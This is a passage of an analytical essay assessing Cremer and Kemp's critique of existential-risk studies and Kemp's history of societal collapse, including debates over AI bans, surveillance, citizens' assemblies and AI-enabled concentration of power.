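The comparison with bans is the weakest part of the paper. Sandberg uses the "unilateralist's curse" to explain the reason for preferring protective technology. Suppose that building some machine would be a mistake, and that each group able to build it has a 1% chance of misjudging this and going ahead. The chance that at least one group builds it is about 5% with five groups and over 99% with 500. A ban must therefore restrain every group, whereas a vaccine or a safety method needs only one willing funder.

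When Cremer and Kemp's preprint appeared, a forum commenter named Rubi called its treatment of this question "egregious" and asked whether none of the 20 or more reviewers had made the case for differential development. The pair replied that such arguments existed but that almost no peer-reviewed evidence supported them as a cornerstone of policy. They seem to have been right about the literature. In their 2022 preprint *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, it was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. But Rubi had asked Cremer and Kemp to answer the obvious counterargument, and their paper doesn't do so.

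Slowing AI development without stopping it could increase the danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI development. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the model's main estimate, a ceiling on risk raises the total chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, because developers spend longer in the dangerous period. For example, a 2% monthly risk adds up to about 18% over ten months, while a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 26% over thirty months. The result changes with the assumptions about how safety research works and how to scale the danger. It also applies only to development that continues slowly through the dangerous period, so it is not an argument against a complete halt.

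### The new campaign for a halt

Some of the people most afraid of extinction from AI now want the kind of ban that Cremer and Kemp said the field ignored. David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor who helped establish Britain's AI Safety Institute, thinks extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course. He told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that his organisation, Evitable, wants enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. He suggests the most robust method would be to stop producing advanced AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares called for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

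According to *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the leading AI laboratories now widely share the view that society should "buy time" to develop protective measures, though they are still building more powerful systems.

The 2021 description of the field as resigned to technology is therefore out of date. It was never true of everyone. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy was already proposing to give up the most dangerous technologies. The campaign supports Cremer and Kemp's argument that a ban deserves serious study, but it fits poorly with their explanation of the field's views. Yudkowsky and Soares came to favor a ban because of the extinction scenario that Kemp considers speculative, which shows that believing in it doesn't commit anyone to building AI.

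### Emergency powers and the vulnerable world

A ban needs enforcement, and the people who enforce it may abuse their powers. Cremer and Kemp count this as a response risk. They call one form of it the "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use an emergency to extend and conceal their authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the act's provisions came to underpin mass surveillance. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where leaders used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size and severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and governments may also use more of these powers when they are already coping badly.

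Their best example is nuclear weapons. Fear of a sudden attack served to justify giving the US president alone the power to launch them. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up the telephone and 25 minutes later 70 million people would be dead. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry calls this arrangement a "thermonuclear monarchy". This is only one case, but nuclear weapons are the only threat on this scale that governments have managed for decades, and the president's power has outlasted the Cold War that produced it.

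Cremer and Kemp fear that existential risk would be an ideal excuse for more of the same, and point to Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it, because too many people can use it and no authority can reliably stop them all. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if they had been easy to make. They need rare materials and costly plants, but Sandberg's worry is that there was no reason in advance why a clever use of household ingredients could not have set off a chain reaction. Bostrom's remedies are much stronger global governance and preventive policing. In one version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officials watch for signs that someone is building a weapon.

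Bostrom presents this as a hypothesis about what a vulnerable world would require. He doesn't claim that our world is vulnerable, and he discusses the danger that such a system would serve a tyrant. Cremer and Kemp think the hypothesis could still do harm. Bostrom published it in a policy journal with a box of policy implications, and a later article told people with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation".

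Bostrom's conditional claim is hard to reject, since most people would accept a great deal of policing if anyone could destroy a city with kitchen equipment. But he also argues that in some scenarios surveillance would have to be in place before the technology was invented, so governments would have to build the surveillance system without knowing whether they needed it. Cremer and Kemp reply that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the organisations most likely to create such dangers, which Kemp elsewhere calls "Agents of Doom", often run the surveillance. Cremer and Kemp would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

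Enforcing a ban on advanced AI wouldn't need freedom tags today. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide, so inspectors could watch factories and electricity supplies instead of citizens, much as nuclear inspectors watch enrichment plants. But existing chips will keep working, and better methods let developers do more with fewer of them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest international monitoring for anyone who owns more than a set number of chips, perhaps as few as eight of the best from 2024. They also accept that governments might have to destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort. Cremer and Kemp criticise Bostrom for a similar idea, that a state commits an act of aggression and may forfeit its sovereignty if it builds technology capable of causing extinction.

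A ban of ten or twenty years could probably rely on monitoring industry. A permanent ban would need to reach further into private life as the computing power needed to build the technology fell, and its supporters would then face Bostrom's problem. Cremer and Kemp want bans to be considered but don't say how governments would enforce them.

### The case for letting the public decide

They propose democracy as a safeguard against bad responses. By democracy, they mean a wide range of people with equal power deliberating and then voting. They suggest citizens' assemblies that would review policies before governments adopt them, and give three reasons.

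The simplest argument for letting the public decide is that everyone bears the risk, so everyone should have a say in whether to take it. This argument doesn't depend on the public being wise, but it does require more than a national vote, because a decision by Americans to build or ban superhuman AI would also affect people in Kenya and Brazil who had no part in it.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that diverse groups judge better, relying on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In Hong and Page's 2004 model, a problem has many possible solutions, each with a score. Every problem-solver searches in a particular way and gets stuck when that method finds nothing better. Group members take turns, each starting where the last one got stuck. Hong and Page proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough random group will outperform a group of the best individuals, because the best individuals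 tend to search alike and get stuck in the same places.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. No individual can be able to find the best solution from every starting point, but whenever the group is at any other solution, somebody in the population must be able to improve on it. All the members must also use the same scores and recognise a better solution when they reach it. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that these conditions make the theorem trivial. The random group is so large that it contains every kind of solver, so by assumption it can't get stuck, while the group of "best" solvers consists of copies of one solver, which can't help each other. Thompson also argued that the benefit Hong and Page credited to diversity in their computer simulation came from randomness.

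Thompson's criticism removes the support for Cremer and Kemp's general claim that gains from diversity "trump" gains from individual accuracy. Hong and Page's theorem also requires everybody to agree which outcomes are better, but Cremer and Kemp themselves complain that people disagree about this when it comes to existential risk. So the theorem can't be used to settle whether a future without advanced AI is a loss. Cremer and Kemp's more modest advice, that a field led by analytic philosophers should recruit people who will notice different mistakes, is sensible and doesn't depend on the theorem.

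The remaining argument is that voters restrain extreme measures because they would be among the casualties. Cremer and Kemp cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and are less likely to go to war, and that citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching action. Yet the nuclear launch system they condemn was developed in a democracy, and American voters have tolerated it for decades. The public can also be cautious about the wrong things. Cremer and Kemp mention complaints that citizens are too risk-averse about nuclear power, and a country that rejects it may burn more coal.

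The American public looks more cautious about AI than the industry does. In February 2026, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In a late May poll by YouGov (2026), majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) agreed that it was moving too fast. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China.

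These answers don't amount to support for a ban or show whom people trust to impose one. When asked who should oversee AI, 28% of the voters in the Fox News poll chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Polls also collect quick reactions, whereas Cremer and Kemp want people to hear evidence and debate it before they decide.

Rubi also objected that future people can't vote, an objection Cremer and Kemp don't address in the paper. It has less force when the risk is extinction in the next few decades, which would kill current voters too. It matters more for choices whose harms would come a century later, and for a permanent ban, which would deny later generations whatever good AI might have done them. Experts have no mandate from those generations either. An assembly could appoint some members to argue on their behalf, but they would have to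 guess what future people will want, as would any panel of philosophers.

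## What does Kemp's history of collapse say about concentrated power and AI?

*Democratising Risk* presents democracy as a safeguard against bad decisions about technology. In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp adds a historical argument for democracy, which is that societies where a few people held power tended to weaken themselves until a war, a drought or an epidemic broke them. He calls such a society a Goliath, meaning a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. He prefers this term to "civilisation", which he thinks flatters societies that lived by slavery and conquest.

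Kemp uses "collapse" to mean that a society's state, economy and population all break down together, fairly quickly and for a long time. A state can fail, an economy can crash or a population can shrink without the others, so the end of a government alone doesn't count as collapse.

### How a few people come to dominate

Kemp argues that for most of the past 300,000 years, people foraged in fairly equal groups. Anyone who tried to rule the others faced mockery, exile or death, and the others could always leave.

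The usual explanation for the end of this equality is that farming produced a surplus that somebody had to manage. In an interview for the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), Kemp objects that people in Papua New Guinea began farming at about the same time as the Egyptians and never formed a state. The Papua New Guineans grew bananas, yams and taro, which don't keep for long. Wheat ripens at a predictable time, grows in the open where a tax collector can see it, and lasts for years in a granary. Kemp calls goods that are easy to see, steal and store "lootable resources".

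A would-be ruler also needs a way to take the grain. Bronze axes and swords were far better than stone or wooden weapons, and a small group could keep these weapons for itself because the metals were scarce and hard to work. Kemp calls them monopolisable weapons. It also helps the ruler if the farmers can't leave. Egyptians lived on a strip of fertile land surrounded by desert, an example of what Kemp calls caged land. Where people could move away easily, rulers had to bargain with them.

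Kemp calls these three conditions "Goliath fuel". They explain how domination becomes possible, and he uses psychology to explain why people want it. He argues that some people want status badly enough to take it by force, that holding power tends to reduce empathy, and that frightened people become more willing to obey a strong leader. This last tendency helps Goliaths spread. In *Humanity's Endgame*, the writer Henry Wismayer explains Kemp's argument that one aggressive city-state would lead its neighbours to turn to strongmen of their own.

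The comparison with Papua New Guinea is not decisive, because its early farmers also lacked bronze weapons, so the crops may not have made the difference. Kemp also reports exceptions to the pattern. The Indus Valley had cities of up to 40,000 people with no sign of a ruling hierarchy, and a study of more than a hundred sites in the Carpathian Basin found farmers who kept wealth fairly even. He takes these cases as evidence that farming societies can resist domination. They also mean that the fuels make a Goliath more likely but not inevitable.

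### Why Goliaths weaken

Once a few people are rich, they can usually get richer, because land gains value faster than wages rise and wealth buys followers, soldiers and influence over the rules. Kemp then draws on the historian Peter Turchin's idea of elite overproduction, in which the number of rich and ambitious people grows faster than the number of top positions. Those who miss out have the money and followers to fight for a place, and the poor, who have less each year, have more reason to join them. Kemp notes that men who had failed the civil service examinations led several of China's rebellions.

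An expanding elite also needs more to live on, and it has already taken whatever was easiest to get. Rome's early conquests paid for free grain and the abolition of taxes in the capital. Later wars were further away and needed a larger army, and the silver mines in Spain began to run out. Kemp calls this "diminishing returns on extraction".

The people with the power to fix a society's problems are the least affected by them and the most attached to existing arrangements. So when a drought or an invasion comes, the society is already poor and divided, and its leaders respond badly. In Kemp's four-part model of risk, the drought is only one part, the hazard, and inequality has worsened two others, the vulnerability and the response.

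The book's opening case is Cahokia, near modern St Louis. Farmers in the area took up maize around 900 CE, and by 1050–1100 the settlement had become a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people with almost 200 earthen mounds. One mound holds 272 burials, many of them victims of ritual sacrifice. Four of the dead are men without heads or hands, and one of two men at the top lay on a blanket of 20,000 shell beads. Kemp infers that a priestly class had taken control. Within a few decades, a farming complex that fed the city had emptied and the city's inhabitants had built a palisade. Half the population left within fifty years, and little more than a century later the whole region was deserted. Native Americans there have no stories about the city, and Kemp suggests they may have chosen to forget it.

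Maize fits the theory well because it is as easy to store and seize as wheat. People left, so the land was evidently not caged, and that may be why the hierarchy didn't last. But Kemp's short account includes no final shock, and the absence of stories is weak evidence of what anybody felt. Riggins (2026), who grew up about 200 miles from Cahokia, reviewed the book in *Peace Magazine*. He has a more favourable impression of Cahokia's people, based partly on their art. He thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality and says little about the cultural works that give life meaning.

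The growth of inequality is easier to measure at Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in Turkey founded about 9,000 years ago. For about a thousand years its people lived in similar houses, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. Then house sizes diverged. By one estimate the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, doubled within three centuries, and a few centuries later the site was empty. Kemp would expect inequality to rise before people abandoned the site, but something else could have caused both changes.

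### What three hundred dead states can show

Kemp built a dataset called Mortality of States, or MOROS, which records when states began and ended and the reasons scholars have given for their end. In the book he says it covers over 300 states across 5,000 years, but he said on The Great Simplification that he started with about 440. Some accounts of the book give a figure of more than 400 societies, which probably comes from the longer initial list. Kemp says only a small share of these states ended in collapse. He also draws on Seshat, a large database of world history, and on a related collection of about 150 crises. He estimates that he looked broadly at hundreds of societies and closely at a couple of dozen.

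The average state lasted 326 years. Empires of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155 years on average, which Kemp takes as a sign that they are more fragile.

In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer, Kemp and colleagues asked whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They used survival analysis, a method from medicine and engineering, to estimate from hundreds of premodern states how likely a state of a given age was to end soon afterwards. They found that the risk rose with age. Kemp told Wismayer that states "seem to become more vulnerable to terminating" over their first two centuries, and after that the risk stays high.

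This rise is striking because weak states tend to end early. Those that reach 150 years should be sturdier than average, which by itself would make the risk fall with age. But gaps in the records could make the risk seem to rise. A kingdom that lasted ten years may have left no trace, and if many such kingdoms are missing, young states will look safer than they were.

Even a perfect list of dates couldn't show why states become more fragile as they age. Growing inequality would fit the pattern, but so would exhausted soil, a rigid bureaucracy or neighbours who learn to fight back. A state can also end through conquest or a change of dynasty while most people's lives change little.

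Kemp links inequality to collapse mainly through case studies in which houses, graves and monuments became more unequal before a decline. But almost every large society of the past was very unequal, including those that survived for centuries. Kemp says that late Rome was about three-quarters of the way to the greatest possible inequality, at which one person takes everything above bare subsistence. He also cites a study of 48 past societies that averaged about the same. If Rome was typical, its level of inequality can't explain why it fell when it did. A better test would compare societies where inequality rose with similar ones where it didn't, and count the collapses in each group.

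Some comparisons between societies support Kemp's view of oligarchy. The archaeologist Peter Peregrine studied how past societies fared when their climates suddenly cooled, and found that the more inclusive ones coped better. A large modern study of natural disasters found that democratic states are more resilient, as are states with more capacity to act. The finding about capacity suggests that a strong central government has benefits that Kemp tends to play down.

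### Who gains when a society falls

Kemp has long doubted that collapse is always a calamity. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019) introduced his early essay on the subject. In the book, he attributes the gloomy view of collapse partly to who left the records. When Egypt's Old Kingdom fell, a provincial governor had an inscription carved in his tomb saying that starving people ate their own children. Kemp accepts that there was drought and conflict but sees little evidence of mass starvation. Ordinary people's tombs became richer in this period, and one set of laments includes long complaints that the poor now own beds and tombs.

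Skeletons are evidence that doesn't depend on what the elite wrote. By the end of the Western Roman Empire, people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been if earlier trends had continued, and they grew taller again after the empire fell. Kemp gives several reasons for the recovery. Labour became scarce, so workers could bargain for more. People who had grown grain to pay taxes ate more meat, and fewer rich landlords lived off them.

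Somalia is his modern example. In the decade after the Barre dictatorship fell in 1991, deaths of mothers in childbirth dropped by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Somalis also gained on most measures relative to people in Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia, so the improvement wasn't simply part of a regional trend.

These figures describe people who survived the disaster. The Black Death also raised wages, after killing up to half of Europe's population, and Kemp himself calls this the "survivor effect". Comparing Somalia under Barre with Somalia ten years later also leaves out the civil war and famine of the early 1990s. Kemp makes a good case that life under many empires was worse than their ruins suggest, and that survivors often did well. Whether collapse was good for people overall depends on how many died. Archaeologists often can't tell, because someone who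 left a city for the countryside is as hard to trace as someone who died.

Kemp doesn't expect a global collapse to have the same benefits. He compares modern society to someone climbing a ladder with no rungs below, who has further to fall with every step up. About 90% of Rome's subjects were farmers who could go on feeding themselves. More than half of people now live in cities, and three grains supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy, with much of the production dependent on fossil fuels. People who left Cahokia could settle somewhere else, but a global collapse would leave few places to go. It could also involve some of the world's roughly 10,000 stockpiled nuclear warheads.

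According to Riggins, the book puts the chance of a global collapse before 2100 at between 20% and 50%. Historical data can't produce that number, because no global society has ever collapsed. It is a personal judgement, like Ord's one-in-six estimate, which Cremer and Kemp criticised. Riggins finds the section on the future the weakest in the book, and thinks this may be partly because past collapses are a poor guide to future ones. Kemp calls the modern world "simply an intensification of the past", yet he also argues that the next collapse would be unlike any before it. Both can be true if the causes are the same and the consequences are worse, but then history supports only his forecast of the causes.

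### Data, drones and the "Silicon Goliath"

"Agents of Doom", Kemp's 2021 essay for BBC Future, argued that a small number of companies and states produce most catastrophic risk. He traced the dangers of nuclear weapons, climate change and new technology to "secretive, unchecked, power", as quoted by CSER. Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, objected that on climate, fossil fuel companies are the pushers but the rest of us are the users. Kemp partly agreed, but pointed to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals whose main producers, he said, knew in the 1970s of possible links to cancer and birth defects. Advanced AI fits his thesis better than oil does, since very few organisations can afford to build the most capable systems.

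In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp applies all three fuels to the present. The lootable resources of today's "Global Goliath" are data, fossil fuels and the fertilisers made from them. Its monopolisable weapons include autonomous drones and thermonuclear warheads. National borders and mass surveillance cage the land. Kilian (2025), in *The Cost of Greatness*, quotes Kemp's description of data as "a crucial new lootable resource". Intelligence agencies collect it to watch people, and companies gather it from the internet to train generative AI. They then use AI to speed up what the system already does, from finding oil to running supply chains. Kemp calls one possible result the "Silicon Goliath", a future in which advanced algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. His next book, which he discussed with Wismayer, is about mass surveillance.

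The comparison between data and grain has a weakness under Kemp's own definition of a lootable resource. When Hagens asked him whether prehistoric musical instruments were lootable, he said no, mainly because nobody needs them to survive. By that test data isn't lootable either, since a farmer who loses the harvest may starve, but people whose messages end up in a training set still have those messages. Data does give its holders power, but mostly by helping them predict and influence people, which Kemp counts as control of information. The advanced chips that run AI are arguably more like grain, because they are valuable, easy to store and possible to seize. This point about chips extends Kemp's theory, as does the next one, about soldiers.

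Kemp gathers evidence that most people are reluctant to kill. Studies of past battles suggest that well over half of combatants often didn't use their weapons, and the US military changed its training around the time of the Vietnam War to overcome this reluctance. Rulers have therefore always depended on persuading or forcing other people to fight for them. Autonomous weapons could remove that dependence, and with it one of the oldest limits on tyranny and one of the ways in which Goliaths have fallen.

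### Would a Goliath run by AI still be cursed?

80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation, now ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems. This puts part of the movement closer to Kemp than the arguments of 2021 suggested. On effective altruism's forum, *The People's History of Collapse* also welcomed his book and agreed that inequality makes societies fragile.

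For Kemp, concentrated power is thousands of years old and AI strengthens it, while 80,000 Hours is mainly concerned with a break from the past. If AI systems can do the work of employees, officials and soldiers, whoever controls those systems may no longer need anyone else's cooperation, and a small group could take power and keep it.

Kemp expects concentrated power to be unstable, while people who fear an AI-enabled takeover worry that it could be permanent. Kemp's history partly supports both views. He says the earliest states broke up partly because their rulers had few means of control, and that later empires had bureaucracies and propaganda to hold them together. AI surveillance could continue that trend, and a machine workforce would neither rebel nor leave. But even a ruler with perfect control could endanger the state by misjudging a pandemic or starting a nuclear war, and Kemp's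 best comparative evidence is that closed governments handle disasters badly.

Kemp's remedies target power in general. He told Wismayer that personal wealth should be limited to $10 million, and that companies and states should pay for the environmental and social damage they cause. He also wants citizens' juries, similar to the assemblies he and Cremer proposed, to make major decisions. In the book he imagines such a jury ruling on the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when some physicists thought there was a tiny chance of igniting the atmosphere. Kemp is almost certain that 100 randomly chosen Americans would have refused to allow the test. That is far from obvious, since the jurors would also have heard that the bomb might end the war with Japan.

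A limit on wealth would reduce billionaires' influence over AI, but a government or a company could still control a powerful system even if nobody in charge was rich. Kemp's theory also predicts that the people with the most to lose from such a limit have the most power to block it. Wismayer told him the list was beginning to sound like a "Rousseauvian fever-dream". Kemp replied that he doesn't want a return to foraging, which would take several planet Earths, but that the situation calls for radical change.

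80,000 Hours focuses more on safeguards specific to AI, such as checking that models don't have hidden loyalties to one person or group. Such checks could help within a few years, while redistributing wealth would probably take much longer, but they would do less about the rivalries that Kemp thinks drive arms races. The two programmes are compatible, and both have to avoid giving everyone dangerous capabilities in order to share power. Citizens' juries have an advantage here because they spread control over decisions without spreading the technology.

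Kemp is more cautious in his most detailed work on governing AI than in his book. In 2020 he, Peter Cihon and Matthijs Maas asked whether the world needs a single international organisation for AI. They thought a central body could have more political weight, avoid duplicated effort and stop countries from seeking out the most lenient forum. But it could also be slow and brittle, and a badly designed one that became entrenched might be worse than a patchwork of smaller institutions. They concluded that its design would matter more than centralisation itself, and recommended watching whether the existing patchwork could organise itself.
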